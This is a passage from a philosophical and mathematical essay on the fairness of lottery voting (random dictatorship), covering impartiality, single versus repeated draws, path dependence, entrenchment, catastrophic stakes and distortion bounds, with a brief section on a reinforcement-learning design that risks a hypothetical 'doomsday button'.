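On what Henning calls the procedural account, a lottery is fair because it keeps bad reasons out of a decision. A rescuer who tosses a coin can't favour people of her own race, for example. Henning agrees that impartiality matters but argues that a lottery is only one way to achieve it. A rescuer who doesn't know Ann's and Ben's birthdays could pick a random day of the year and save whoever has the next birthday. If Ann's birthday is a week before Ben's, Ann has about a 98 percent chance of being saved. The odds are very unequal, but the rescuer has shown no favouritism. Henning thinks the rescuer may even just pick somebody, as people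 do when they ask a stranger the time in a crowded street.

Hidden prejudice might guide her choice, but Henning replies that it could just as easily affect the earlier judgment that the two claims are equal. A sexist might never toss the coin because he would think the man more deserving. So a lottery protects against only some prejudice, though that protection may still be a good reason to hold one.

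Henning writes about rescues and organ transplants, but his argument matters even more for voting, because majority rule is also impartial. It counts ballots without regard to who cast them. If fairness required only keeping out bad reasons, a one-off majority vote would be as fair as a one-off draw. To show that random dictatorship is fairer, its defenders must argue that the losers were entitled to a chance.

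Henning also considers a public agency that must repeatedly choose between a man and a woman with equal claims. The agency could toss a coin once to decide which sex goes first, then alternate. Everyone would have an even chance, and the sexes would share the benefits equally. He argues that even this coin toss is unnecessary, because an official could pick one of the two sequences or work to a quota. This is a good argument against holding a separate lottery for each case in a long series, but it doesn't apply to a single irreversible decision, where there is nothing to alternate.

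### Exchanging outcomes for chances

Saunders says that factions give up proportional outcomes in favour of proportional chances. He seems to be describing a bargain, and a bargain can change what people are entitled to. If two people who share a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim to drive it that afternoon. Henning examines this idea as the ideal consent account, which says that a lottery is required because everyone concerned has sufficient reason to agree to it.

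He objects that people in need have usually not agreed to anything. If they ought to agree because a lottery is fair, then its fairness justifies using it and their consent adds little. If they would agree only because they fear that the rescuer will otherwise treat them worse, they consent under duress. He compares this to "allowing" someone to beat you up because you fear he might do something worse.

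In the single vote, B's supporters would gain from the exchange because their chance of winning would rise from zero to 25 percent. A's supporters would give up a certain win for a 75 percent chance, so they have no self-interested reason to accept.

People who didn't know which faction they belonged to would not agree to the lottery for a single vote, but they might agree to it for a long series. In a single vote, a person with a 75 percent chance of being an A supporter has a 75 percent chance of getting her way under majority rule and a 62.5 percent chance under the lottery. In a long series with permanent factions, she would get her way either always or never under majority rule, and about 75 or 25 percent of the time under the lottery. If each additional win matters less to her than the one before, so that she values her share of wins at its square root, majority rule is worth 0.75 to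 her and the lottery about 0.77. She then has a reason to consent to the lottery that she would not have for a single draw.

Saunders's exchange is more convincing as a claim about second-best fairness than as a bargain, because B's supporters don't give up anything they could have had. A single vote can never produce proportional outcomes.

### What the losers can be told

Spiekermann argues that whoever runs a lottery owes the loser, after the draw, a good reason to accept the result. In his view, equal odds are not enough, because it must also be true that the result could easily have gone the other way and that the loser, as the person she now is, could have won.

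Spiekermann illustrates this with the random numbers that Dutch universities once used to allocate places on popular courses. Imagine reusing those numbers 25 years later to settle a dispute between two graduates who have forgotten them. Both had the same odds when the university drew the numbers. But with a lower number, the loser would have studied in another city, made different friends and become a different person, so it would be hollow to tell him that he could easily have won. The loser of a coin toss could easily have won, because the slightest disturbance of the coin would have reversed the result. Spiekermann thinks that giving the loser this kind of chance respects him as an individual and spares him from discovering that his hopes had been empty all along.

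Spiekermann's examples all involve equal claims, but by "easily" he means that a different result would have taken only a small change, whatever its probability. His argument can therefore be extended to factions of different sizes. Under random dictatorship, one more shake of the box might have brought out a ballot for B. Under majority rule, B would have won only if 26 of A's supporters had voted differently. So even after a single draw, B's supporters can truthfully be told that they could easily have won. But after a majority vote they can be told that more people wanted A, and Spiekermann's argument doesn't show which is the better reason.

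The losers of a single draw have almost no way to tell from its result whether it was honest, because a rigged draw looks just like an honest one. This makes it especially important whether fairness requires a real chance, as Broome and Spiekermann hold, or whether what matters is that people think the device is unbiased, as Elster (1987) writes in *Taming Chance*. A longer series of draws can reveal bias. In the American military draft lottery of 1940, which had 9,000 numbers, the first 2,400 draws included none between 300 and 600, which was strong evidence of poor mixing.

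Elster retells the story of Darius and his rivals, who agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius made sure he would win by having his horse meet a mare there beforehand. Participants in a one-off lottery need to inspect the arrangements before the draw, because there will be no later draws to expose a fault.

### Peirce's puzzle

The arguments above depend on a 25 percent chance meaning something when there is only one draw. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised a difficulty with this in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), where he treated probability as a frequency over a long run of cases. He imagined someone who must draw a single card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has the reverse. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. The person should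 obviously choose the mostly red pack, but if probabilities only describe what happens in the long run, it is hard to explain why, because this person will never draw again.

Peirce answered that reasoning about chances makes sense only for people who identify with an unlimited community, whose many draws make up a long run. Hilary Putnam revived the puzzle in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) and found this answer unbelievable, because a person facing torture would choose the pack with better odds for his own sake, whether or not he cared about the community. Putnam concluded that we recognize an obligation to follow the odds and can't derive that obligation from anything more basic.

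Some accounts of probability apply to single cases. Spiekermann, for example, defines an event's objective chance relative to the widest evidence that is or could be available beforehand, and a single toss has a chance in this sense. The puzzle would undermine the fairness of a one-off lottery if probability were nothing but long-run frequency, because "a 25 percent chance" would then not apply to a single draw, and nobody could have a fair chance in it.

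If single draws do have probabilities, the puzzle is why it is prudent for someone who will draw only once to be guided by the odds. This could still be a problem for Broome's view, since a chance can hardly stand in for a good if people have no reason to want the chance. But Peirce and Putnam both assumed that the mostly red pack was the right choice and disagreed only about why. B's supporters are likewise right to prefer 25 ballots in the box to none. And if fairness consists in giving every voter one ballot, it doesn't depend on solving the puzzle.

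Repeating the lottery doesn't solve this problem either. Over 400 independent draws, a faction with a quarter of the members has about a 98 percent chance of winning between 80 and 120 times. But that series will also happen only once, so someone who sees no reason to trust odds of 25 in 26 when drawing a single card has no better reason to trust odds of 98 in 100 for a single series.

### Dislike of risk

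Some people may accept that a one-off lottery is fair and still not want to take the gamble. Take again the city that lets one draw decide who controls its $100 million, and suppose each faction values money at the square root of the amount in millions. The smaller faction's one-in-four chance of the whole budget is worth 2.5 to it, the same as a guaranteed $6.25 million, so it would prefer a guaranteed $25 million, which is worth 5. The larger faction would also prefer a division, because a guaranteed $75 million is worth about 8.7 to it and its chance of the whole budget is worth 7.5.

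This is a strong reason to divide the budget if the group can. But the complaint is about waste, and both factions share it. The lottery still gave each of them a proportional chance.

Where the options are indivisible, dislike of risk gives the minority no reason to prefer majority rule to a lottery, because it would certainly lose under majority rule and the lottery's worst result is that same loss. A's supporters have more to fear from a lottery, but they would object to a 75 percent chance even if they didn't mind risk, because they would be sure to win under majority rule. Dislike of risk therefore counts against a one-off lottery mainly when a tolerable compromise is available or when one of the options is terrible.

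### How people judge a coin toss

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, ran ten experiments, mostly with students at Dutch universities, on when people accept chance as a way of deciding. In their main scenario, a hospital has one intensive care place and two patients who will die without it. One is a woman of 69. The other is a man of 32 who caused the accident that injured them both. One group of participants judged whether the arguments for saving either patient were stronger or whether they were equally strong. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. The researchers used the same design for less serious decisions:

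| Decision | Participants | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: most appropriate action | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care: fairest action | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| A kidney for one of two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

In the medical cases, many participants who thought neither side had the stronger argument apparently still refused to toss a coin. The gap was not statistically significant in the last two cases.

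The paper's subtitle is "Inappropriate but fair", but participants called the coin fair only in a limited sense. In one experiment with 242 people, the doctors had already decided to use a random method, and participants ranked four of them. Of the 81 who ranked them for fairness, 39 percent put the coin first, ahead of letting a nurse decide, choosing a room number and drawing a name. Another 144 people rated a coin toss by itself, and those who judged its fairness in the intensive care case gave it an average of 2.8 out of 10. When the patients were two middle-aged women with nothing to distinguish them, the average was 3.5, or 5.3 among participants who had already rated the original case.

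Several experiments tested whether changing the scenario would make the coin more acceptable. Giving the losing patient a 40 percent chance of survival instead of certain death made no difference. Among 314 participants, stressing that the two doctors were deadlocked raised support for the coin from 23 to 48 percent. In the kidney case, 81 people rated the acceptability of a toss at 3.7 out of 10 on average, but this rose to 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. This fits the procedural account, since people found the coin more acceptable when they had a specific reason to fear bias.

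The wording of the option had the largest effect. In an experiment with 152 people, 30 percent of those offered a coin toss chose it. When the option was "a random device", 67 percent chose it, and when it was to give both patients "an equal chance", 78 percent did. Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of equal chances in principle but dislike them in practice. In their view, a coin toss satisfies people's sense of fair distribution but offends their sense of fair procedure, because they expect a decision to be based on reasons.

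In these results, the high stakes seem to have put people off lotteries, rather than the fact that there was only one decision. Every scenario involved a single decision, yet about half the participants accepted a coin for the evening out. The evidence is indirect, because different groups of students responded to the scenarios and none of the experiments included a series of decisions. Keren and Teigen also cite a representative Swiss survey from 1997 on where to put nuclear waste, a collective decision with very high stakes, in which only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable.

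The experiments can't show whether a patient who loses a coin toss has been wronged. Support for equal chances more than doubled when the question didn't mention a coin, and it is hard to see how that change in wording could affect what anyone is owed. In an unpublished follow-up, people also disliked a doctor's use of a coin to choose between two treatments for the same patient, although no other patient could be treated unfairly. At least part of what people dislike is making serious decisions without reasons. Elster had already suggested that "rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason".

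Intuitions in favour of lotteries are no more reliable. Henning admits to having them, but he doubts that anyone would blame a lifeboat captain who had no coin and simply picked someone to save. The participants considered even odds between two patients, with no votes, which is unlike random dictatorship. Saunders points out that a ballot drawn at random still contains an option that somebody chose deliberately, so it might conflict less than a coin toss with people's wish for decisions based on reasons.

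One draw can't provide proportional shares. If chances matter only as a means to proportional shares, a one-off random dictatorship is no fairer than majority rule, which is also impartial. But if Broome is right that a chance partly satisfies a claim, B's supporters get as much from a single draw as from any one draw in a series of 400.

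## Path dependence and lock-in

A quarter of the voters have a 25 percent chance of winning each draw, whether there is one draw or 400, as long as no result affects later votes. But results often do affect later votes. A policy can attract new residents who like it, one tram line can make the next more useful, and a winner can abolish the vote. Path dependence means that an early result changes the odds, options or voters in later decisions, and lock-in means that later decisions can no longer reverse a result in practice.

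### Pólya's urn

A simple model of path dependence comes from the mathematician George Pólya. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* reports that he used it to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things. An urn starts with one white ball for the minority and three black balls for the majority. Each decision is made by drawing a ball, letting its side win, and returning it to the urn with another ball of the same colour. The added ball represents a new voter who was attracted by the decision and agrees with it.

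The minority has a 25 percent chance of winning the first decision, which would give it two of the five balls, or 40 percent. If it loses, it has one of the five, or 20 percent. Its expected share after the draw is therefore 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 percent, the same as before. The same holds at every later step. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale, and *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) analyses the urn as one. Before the first draw, the minority's chance of winning the fiftieth decision is therefore also 25 percent.

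As the draws go on, the minority's share of decisions settles at a random value. If the minority starts with one ball against three, this value has a Beta(1,3) distribution, so the chance of a long-run share above x is (1 − x)³. The minority has a one-in-eight chance of getting more than half of all decisions and a 14 percent chance of getting less than 5 percent. It has only a 17 percent chance of coming within 5 points of its proportional share of 25 percent.

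The standard deviation of the long-run share is about 19 points. Five independent draws leave the same spread, so the effective number of decisions never exceeds five, however long the series. The table compares the urn with independent draws for a faction that starts with a quarter of the votes:

| Decisions | No wins: independent draws | No wins: urn | Standard deviation of share: independent draws | Standard deviation of share: urn |
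|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 43 points | 43 points |
| 4 | 32% | 43% | 22 points | 27 points |
| 20 | 0.3% | 13% | 10 points | 21 points |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.9% | 4.3 points | 20 points |
| 400 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 2.2 points | 19 points |

Early results matter far more than late ones. The first draw makes a difference of 20 points to the minority's share, but once the urn holds 100 balls, the next draw makes a difference of only about one point. A minority that loses the first ten decisions has one ball out of 14 and can expect to win only 7 percent of later decisions, compared with 25 percent if the draws were independent.

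*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives a theorem showing that the urn produces any sequence of results with the same probability as a two-stage procedure. Somebody first picks a share at random from the beta distribution and keeps it secret. Every decision is then an independent draw in which the minority's chance of winning equals that share. A group that uses the urn for a thousand decisions is, in effect, letting a single hidden draw fix how often the minority will win.

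The effect of early luck depends on how many supporters each win brings. In a very long series, the effective number of decisions is one plus the ratio of the starting number of balls to the number each win adds. In a town of 100 voters where each win brings in one supporter, the effective number is 101, so luck in the early votes has little effect. It falls to five if each win brings in 25 supporters, and to two if each win brings in 100.

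Reinforcement of this kind isn't always a fault. Saunders sees an advantage of lottery voting in the possibility that a wise minority might get its way, prove to be right and win over voters for later decisions. But this advantage depends on good policies gaining more supporters than bad ones. In the urn, a win adds a supporter whatever the merits of the policy, so the minority's eventual share reflects only luck. Each vote still gives both sides proportional chances, because the newcomers have as much right to be counted as anyone else. Someone who thinks fairness depends only on the chances can find nothing wrong with the urn, even when it leaves a quarter of the original voters with almost nothing.

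Winning can also reduce a side's support. If each draw added a ball of the losing colour instead, the side with more balls would usually win, so its share would usually fall, and both shares would settle at a half. This removes the effect of early luck, but it also removes the difference in size between the factions, so it doesn't make the shares proportional either.

### Increasing returns

In Pólya's urn, both sides keep winning some of the time, but *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies markets where one side ends up with everything. Arthur, an economist, had set out the model in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies compete, and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Half the buyers start out preferring one and half the other. They arrive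 in random order, and each picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

A random dictatorship does much the same for a group by picking a person at random and doing what that person prefers. Suppose a town draws one voter's ballot at random each year to decide whether to build a tram line or a bus route. Half the voters are tram lovers, who value a tram line at 10 and a bus route at 7. The other half are bus lovers, whose values are reversed. Each existing line adds 1 to the value of a new line of the same type, because passengers can change between them.

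At first, the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. But once there are four more tram lines than bus routes, the advantage of the larger network outweighs the bus lovers' preference, and they vote for trams too. Every ballot then names the tram, so it wins every draw and its lead keeps growing. The same would happen in reverse if buses got four ahead. One or the other must happen eventually, after 16 years on average.

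The odds depend on how strongly voters are attached to each option. If the bus lovers would hold out until trams led by 12, while the tram lovers would still give up when buses led by four, trams would have a one-in-four chance of taking over for good. The expected long-run share for trams is 25 percent, as it is for the minority in Pólya's urn, but trams end up with either all the later decisions or none. The standard deviation is 43 percentage points, the same as for a single draw.

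Arthur found that an observer who knows everyone's preferences, but not the order in which they will choose, can't predict which technology will lock in. He also found that the winner need not be the better technology in the long run, because the loser might have improved more if people had adopted it. Once the gap is wide, small subsidies can't bring the loser back, and a large enough subsidy may drive out the other technology. In some cases neither option is better, as with the direction in which clock hands turn. The clock in Florence cathedral, whose face Paolo Uccello painted in 1443, has a single hand that turns anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550.

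Returns sometimes diminish. If each new park makes another park less welcome, even to people who like parks, voters turn to whatever the town has neglected. Neither side can get far ahead, and in Arthur's model with equal numbers of each type of adopter, each option's share settles at a half. If the benefits of a larger network stop growing at some point, two competing technologies can both survive. But where returns keep increasing, looking ahead may not prevent lock-in, and Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make it more likely.

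Once the town has locked in to trams, its voters unanimously choose more trams. Even the bus lovers prefer another tram line, given what the town has already built. They would have preferred a bus network of the same size, but that option is never on the ballot. The lottery seems to be working perfectly because nobody loses these votes.

### When the winner stops the draws

In these models, the group keeps drawing even after the result is certain. A winner may instead end the draws by abolishing elections or making a change that nobody can undo. An outcome is called absorbing if no further draws follow it.

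If every faction would entrench itself after winning, the number of planned votes makes no difference. The group may have scheduled 400 votes, but the first winner cancels the other 399. A faction with a quarter of the members has a 25 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing, as in a single draw.

The result is worse if only some factions would do this. Suppose 99 percent of voters would always hold the next vote, while a faction of the other 1 percent would entrench itself as soon as it won. Its chance of taking over within n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39 percent after 50 draws, just over half after 69 and 95 percent after 300, and approaches 100 percent as the draws continue.

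Correlation and unequal stakes made a faction's share more variable but did not change its expected share. Entrenchment also changes the expected share. If the group has planned 100 decisions, the 1 percent faction can expect to control 37 of them, including those it settles by decree after taking over. Each draw that takes place gives every faction a proportional chance, but the series as a whole favours the faction that would end the draws after winning one.

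If several factions would entrench themselves after winning a lottery, their chances of ending up in power depend only on their vote shares relative to one another. Suppose one has 1 percent of the votes, another has 3 percent, and the remaining 96 percent would keep holding lotteries. In the long run, the smaller faction rules with probability one quarter and the larger with probability three quarters, which leaves the 96 percent with no share of power.

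This gives tolerant factions a reason to change their minds. Suppose a group is divided 75 to 25, and the majority would keep drawing after winning but the minority wouldn't. The minority has a 94 percent chance of taking over within ten draws. If the majority also resolved to entrench itself, it would have a 75 percent chance of ruling for good instead of being almost sure to lose everything. The same applies to the minority, so each side does better by entrenching itself whatever the other does. If both do so, the series becomes a single draw. Each side's expected share is the same as if both had kept drawing, but the result is now all or nothing, which is worse for both if they dislike risk.

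The takeover becomes certain only if the dangerous faction keeps its support. If its share of the votes halved after every draw, starting at 1 percent, its total chance would never exceed 2 percent. Saunders suggests excluding options with less than about 10 percent support and letting courts strike down unjust policies. The threshold would keep out the 1 percent faction, but a faction with steady 15 percent support would have a 96 percent chance of winning within 20 draws and entrenching itself. Courts could stop that faction only if winning didn't let it replace the judges.

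Majority rule prevents small factions from entrenching themselves, since they never win, but a majority that wants to entrench itself succeeds at the first vote. In a single vote, the lottery would give the minority a chance to prevent this. Over a long series of votes, this advantage disappears, because the majority needs to win only one draw and gets another each time it loses.

### The doomsday button

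Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, encountered this problem while looking for a way to build a machine that acts well even though its designers don't know which moral theory is right. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Each moral theory has a credence, the designers' degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to one. They want each theory to influence the machine in proportion to the theory's credence, regardless of the units in which right and wrong are measured under that theory.

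Random dictatorship can be applied to a machine that is uncertain which moral theory is right. Each time the machine must act, it draws a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and does what the theory recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a "doomsday button" that a theory with a credence of only 0.1 percent recommends pressing. If the machine makes a new draw for every action, it is "asymptotically guaranteed" to press the button, because that theory has to be drawn only once.

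The table sets the benefits of repetition beside the dangers. The column for the ordinary faction assumes that nobody entrenches themselves.

| Draws | Standard deviation of a quarter-sized faction's share | Chance that a 1% faction has entrenched itself | Chance that a 0.1% theory has had the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 points | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 10 points | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 63% | 9.5% |
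| 400 | 2.2 points | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | practically 100% | 99.3% |

A machine that acts ten times a second makes 5,000 draws in less than ten minutes, while a town that votes once a month would take more than 400 years to make as many.

Repeating a lottery helps when decisions are reversible but does harm when some results are irreversible. Over a long series of votes, an ordinary faction wins close to its proportional share, but every dangerous faction also gets more chances to win, and any such win could make that vote the last. Writers who say that lotteries suit frequent decisions usually have reversible ones in mind, such as where to have lunch.

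Holding the draws at the same time avoids much of this risk. In a legislature with 435 districts, a party with 1 percent support in every district can expect four or five seats. It can't cancel the other draws, because they all take place before its members take office. Draws held one after another lack this protection, since each winner can act before the next draw.

Ecoffet and Lehman consider making a single draw over whole policies, which in reinforcement learning are rules for what to do in every situation. The designers would draw one theory at the start, and the machine would follow that theory's policy from then on. The total chance of pressing the button would then be 0.1 percent. However, a theory with a credence of 25 percent would determine all of the machine's actions or none of them, rather than a share of them.

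They also doubt that there would be only one draw. If many teams build such machines and each makes its own draw, the risks add up again. With 1,000 teams, the chance that at least one machine presses a button is 63 percent, the same as for one machine making 1,000 draws. Designers may also change their credences as they learn more, and each change requires a new draw. With monthly revisions over ten years, the chance would reach about 11 percent.

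A designer could deal with the revisions by keeping the original random number, so that there is only one draw. Suppose the number lies between 0 and 1, and the machine follows the dangerous theory only if the number is below that theory's credence. The total chance of disaster is then the highest value the credence ever reaches, however often the designers revise it. If the credence never rises above 0.3 percent, neither does the chance of disaster. Spiekermann objected to using old random numbers to settle disputes between people, but his concern was what we owe the loser, and nobody owes a moral theory a real chance. Separate teams could keep the risk low in the same way if they agreed to share one public number.

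### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher gave a separate, economic reason for caution about irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A community that preserves a wilderness can still develop it after learning that it is worth little, but development can't be undone if the community learns that the wilderness was worth more than anyone thought. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even if no one dislikes risk.

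Suppose a town can build houses in a wood now or wait. The houses would be worth 10 in each of two periods. The wood is worth 6 in the first period and, with equal probability, either 20 or nothing in the second. The town will learn which before the second period begins.

- Building now is worth 10 + 10 = 20.
- Keeping the wood in both periods, whatever the news, is worth 6 + 10 = 16 on average.
- Keeping it now and deciding later is worth 6 in the first period. In the second, the town gets 20 if the news is good and 10 from building if it is bad, an average of 15. The total is 21.

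A town that compared only the two fixed plans would build. The chance to learn adds 5 to the value of waiting, which reverses the decision here. But if the wood were worth only 4 in the first period, waiting would be worth 19, and the town should build at once.

The extra value of waiting depends on how well the town uses what it learns, which puts a lottery at a disadvantage. Suppose that, after the news, 80 percent of the voters favour whichever option is now better. Under majority rule the town always takes that option, and waiting is worth 21. Under random dictatorship the town takes the worse option one time in five. The second period is then worth 18 on average after good news and 8 after bad, or 13 overall, so waiting is worth 19, less than building at once. For waiting to be worth at least as much as building at once under the lottery, at least 90 percent of the voters would have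 to favour the better option. A group that will decide by lottery later may therefore have less reason to keep its options open.

If the town keeps voting, the lottery also treats the two sides unequally. Suppose a quarter of the voters want to build, the rest want to keep the wood, and the town draws a ballot every year. Each draw gives both sides proportional chances, but building is permanent, so the builders have to win only once while their opponents have to win every year. After ten years the wood has a 6 percent chance of still standing.

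The town could correct this by spreading one proportional chance over the whole period. If it gave the builders a 2.8 percent chance each year instead of 25 percent, the wood would have a 75 percent chance of surviving ten years, matching the share of voters who want to keep it. The town would have to choose the period in advance and know which option is irreversible. It would also have to give up the simple rule of one ballot per voter, because in each draw a vote for the wood would count for far more than a vote for houses.

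### Letting voters decide how long a result lasts

Saunders proposes protecting each policy for a set period, which the group would choose in a separate vote at the same time as it votes on the policy. Voters would therefore choose the period before they knew who had won. They would have to weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy they dislike against the protection they would want for their own, and Saunders expects this to make them converge on a reasonable period.

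The best part of the proposal is its timing. A faction that has already won would like its policy to last as long as possible, but one that may still lose has to consider that the same long period could protect its opponents' policy.

It is less clear that voters would agree on how long each period should last. If support stays the same and the group draws again whenever a period ends, a faction with a quarter of the votes will have its policy in force a quarter of the time on average, whether the period is one year or ten. People who care only about that average have no reason to prefer one length to another. Those who dislike uncertainty would want short periods, because more frequent draws make the faction's share of the time more predictable. Over thirty years, the standard deviation of that share is 8 percentage points with annual draws, 25 with ten-year periods and 43 if the first result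 lasts throughout. People who find changes of policy disruptive would want long periods.

The period a faction prefers also depends on how it expects its support to change. A faction that has 60 percent of the votes but expects to shrink should ask for a long period, because its odds are best now. A growing minority should ask for a short one. The vote on the period could then become another contest between the same factions, with a declining majority trying to lock in its advantage.

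Saunders doesn't specify how the group counts the votes on the period, and much would depend on this. If the group draws a ballot at random to set the period too, a faction with 1 percent of the votes that always writes "for ever" has a 63 percent chance of having its ballot drawn at least once in a hundred votes. An ordinary policy that the group could easily have reversed would then become permanent. Taking the median of voters' periods would be much safer, since a small faction can hardly move it. But more than half of the voters could still impose a permanent period, so the group would also need an upper limit that no vote under the scheme can change.

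Protecting each decision to keep the wood for a fixed period does help it survive. With annual draws and a quarter of the voters wanting to build, the wood has about a 0.02 percent chance of lasting thirty years. If each decision to keep it holds for ten years, there are only three draws, and the chance rises to 42 percent. With a thirty-year period, it is 75 percent. Longer periods bring the builders' total chance closer to their share of the votes because they have fewer opportunities to win.

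Protecting a decision from being reopened for a fixed period constrains a group only if the decision is reversible. Suppose a group draws lots to decide whether to keep a wood or build on it, and the result is protected for ten years. If the draw favours keeping the wood, those who wanted to build get another chance when the ten years end. If it favours building, those who wanted to keep the wood get no such chance, because the trees have already been cut down.

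## Catastrophic outcomes and the lottery's blindness to stakes

Losing a wood is permanent, but a town can live without one. Other options could ruin most of the people who vote against them, and random dictatorship doesn't make such options less likely to win. A faction with a share q of the voters wins with probability q, whether its option would cost each of the others $1 or $1 million.

Suppose a coastal town of 10,000 voters must decide whether to remove its sea wall. A hundred live on a hill, where the wall spoils the view, and each would gain $1,000 from its removal. The other 9,900 live by the shore and want to keep it. Under random dictatorship, the wall has a 1 percent chance of coming down.

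If the wall protects only a footpath, removing it would cost each shore dweller $1, or $9,900 in total. The expected loss from the lottery would be $99, less than the hill dwellers' expected gain of $1,000. If the wall protects people's homes, removing it would cost each shore dweller $1 million, or $9.9 billion in total. The expected loss would then be $99 million, but the hill dwellers' expected gain would still be $1,000.

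If the lottery picks an option with probability q, and that option would cause the other voters a total loss of L, the expected loss is qL, which has no upper limit because L has none. A smaller faction reduces the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it. If only one voter in the town wanted the wall removed, the expected loss would still be about $1 million.

A ballot records which option a voter prefers, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. The stakes can therefore affect the result only by changing someone's first choice. Many hill dwellers might vote to keep the wall once they learned what it protected. But if 20 of them still voted against keeping it, the expected loss would be about $20 million.

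Majority rule ignores stakes too. If 60 percent of the town lived on the hill, a majority vote would certainly flood the other 40 percent, while the lottery would give them a 40 percent chance of keeping the wall. Which rule is more dangerous depends on how much support terrible options usually have. Suppose a terrible option comes up in each of 100 votes, with 60 percent support in one and 2 percent in the rest. Majority rule adopts one terrible option, and the lottery adopts 2.6 on average. If support in the other 99 votes were 0.2 percent, the lottery's average would fall to 0.8.

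Elster thinks even a tiny chance of a "lunatic fringe" coming to power is unacceptable. He argues that people who worry about nuclear accidents with a probability of about one in ten million might well fear even less likely political accidents that could do much more harm. In an electorate of ten million, each voter has a one in ten million chance of being drawn. But majorities have also brought fanatics to power, so a fair comparison would need an estimate of how often that happens.

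### Average costs and rare disasters

A result from the study of voting rules seems to contradict the claim that the expected loss has no ceiling. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) cite a proof that random dictatorship's expected social cost is never more than three times the lowest possible. In their model, voters and options are points in a space, and an option's social cost is the sum of its distances from all the voters. A rule's distortion is the highest ratio, across all arrangements of the points, of the expected social cost of its result to the social cost of the best option. They note that random dictatorship's distortion of 3 is the lowest possible for any rule under which voters can never gain by lying.

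The sea wall does not fit this model because distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. If costs were distances, the shore dwellers would stand at "keep", which costs them nothing, and the hill dwellers would stand at "remove", 1,000 away from "keep". "Remove" would then also be only 1,000 away from the shore dwellers, but it costs each of them $1 million. The bound applies only where a faction that could impose a huge loss on others would itself suffer a comparable loss if it didn't get its way. In the town, keeping the wall costs the hill dwellers $100,000 in total, while the lottery's expected cost is about $99.1 million, or 991 times as much.

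Even where the bound holds, it limits a ratio. If every distance were a million times greater, the expected cost would be too.

A lottery can also have a low average cost despite a small chance of disaster. Fain and colleagues therefore use a second measure, squared distortion, which squares the ratio of the actual cost to the lowest possible cost before averaging. An outcome with 100 times the lowest cost then enters the average as 10,000 instead of 100.

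Suppose 99 of 100 voters stand at option X and one dissenter stands at option Y, 1 unit away. X has a social cost of 1 and Y has a social cost of 99. Under random dictatorship, the ratio of the chosen option's social cost to the lowest possible social cost is 1 with 99 percent probability and 99 with 1 percent probability. The average ratio is 1.98, but the average of its square is 99. If there are a million voters, including one dissenter, the average ratio is just under 2 and the average of its square is 999,999.

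A majority vote would avoid this by choosing X. However, Fain and colleagues proved that when there are many options, no rule can avoid the problem if it uses only voters' favourites or their top few choices. The squared distortion of any such rule grows at least in proportion to the number of options.

In the proof for favourites, each of n voters has a different favourite, so any rule must give at least one of these options a probability of 1/n or more. The ballots don't show how voters feel about each other's favourites, so that option could be far from everyone except its one supporter, while all the other options and voters are close together. The rule would then have at least a 1/n chance of choosing an option that is many times farther from the voters overall than the best one. When this distance is squared, it outweighs the small probability.

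Their remedy is a rule called Random Referee. It draws three voters at random, possibly the same one more than once. Two of them name their favourites, and the third chooses between those favourites. The rule's squared distortion is at most 21, however many voters and options there are.

With two options, a faction wins under this rule only if it supplies at least two of the three draws, which has a probability of 3q² − 2q³. The hill dwellers' chance falls from 1 percent to 0.03 percent, and the town's expected loss falls from $99 million to about $3 million. But the chance of a faction with a quarter of the voters also falls, from 25 percent to 16 percent, so it is no longer proportional. Random Referee is also ex post efficient, because it always selects somebody's favourite, so by Gibbard's theorem it can't be strategyproof when there are three or more options, and voters can sometimes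 gain by voting dishonestly.

### What each voter can be sure of

In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin study what a rule assures each member rather than the loss it imposes on the whole group. A rule's guarantee is the result a voter can secure even if everyone else votes to harm her. They describe it by her chances of getting her worst option, her second worst, and so on up to her best. A guarantee is maximal if no other guarantee improves on it.

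Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with three people and six options. The group could ignore everyone's preferences and draw one of the six. It could let each person veto one option and then draw from those that remain. Or it could use random dictatorship, but a voter then faces a two-thirds chance of her worst option if it is the other two's favourite. Bogomolnaia and colleagues improve on random dictatorship by drawing from three different options whenever the favourites disagree, adding an arbitrary third option if two people name the same one.

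The table gives each guarantee and its value to a voter who rates her options from 0 to 5. The last column gives this value if her worst option is a catastrophe worth −1,000 instead of 0.

| Method | Guaranteed chances | Value if the worst option is worth 0 | Value if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from all six options | 1/6 for each | 2.5 | −164 |
| Ordinary random dictatorship | 2/3 worst, 1/3 best | 1.7 | −665 |
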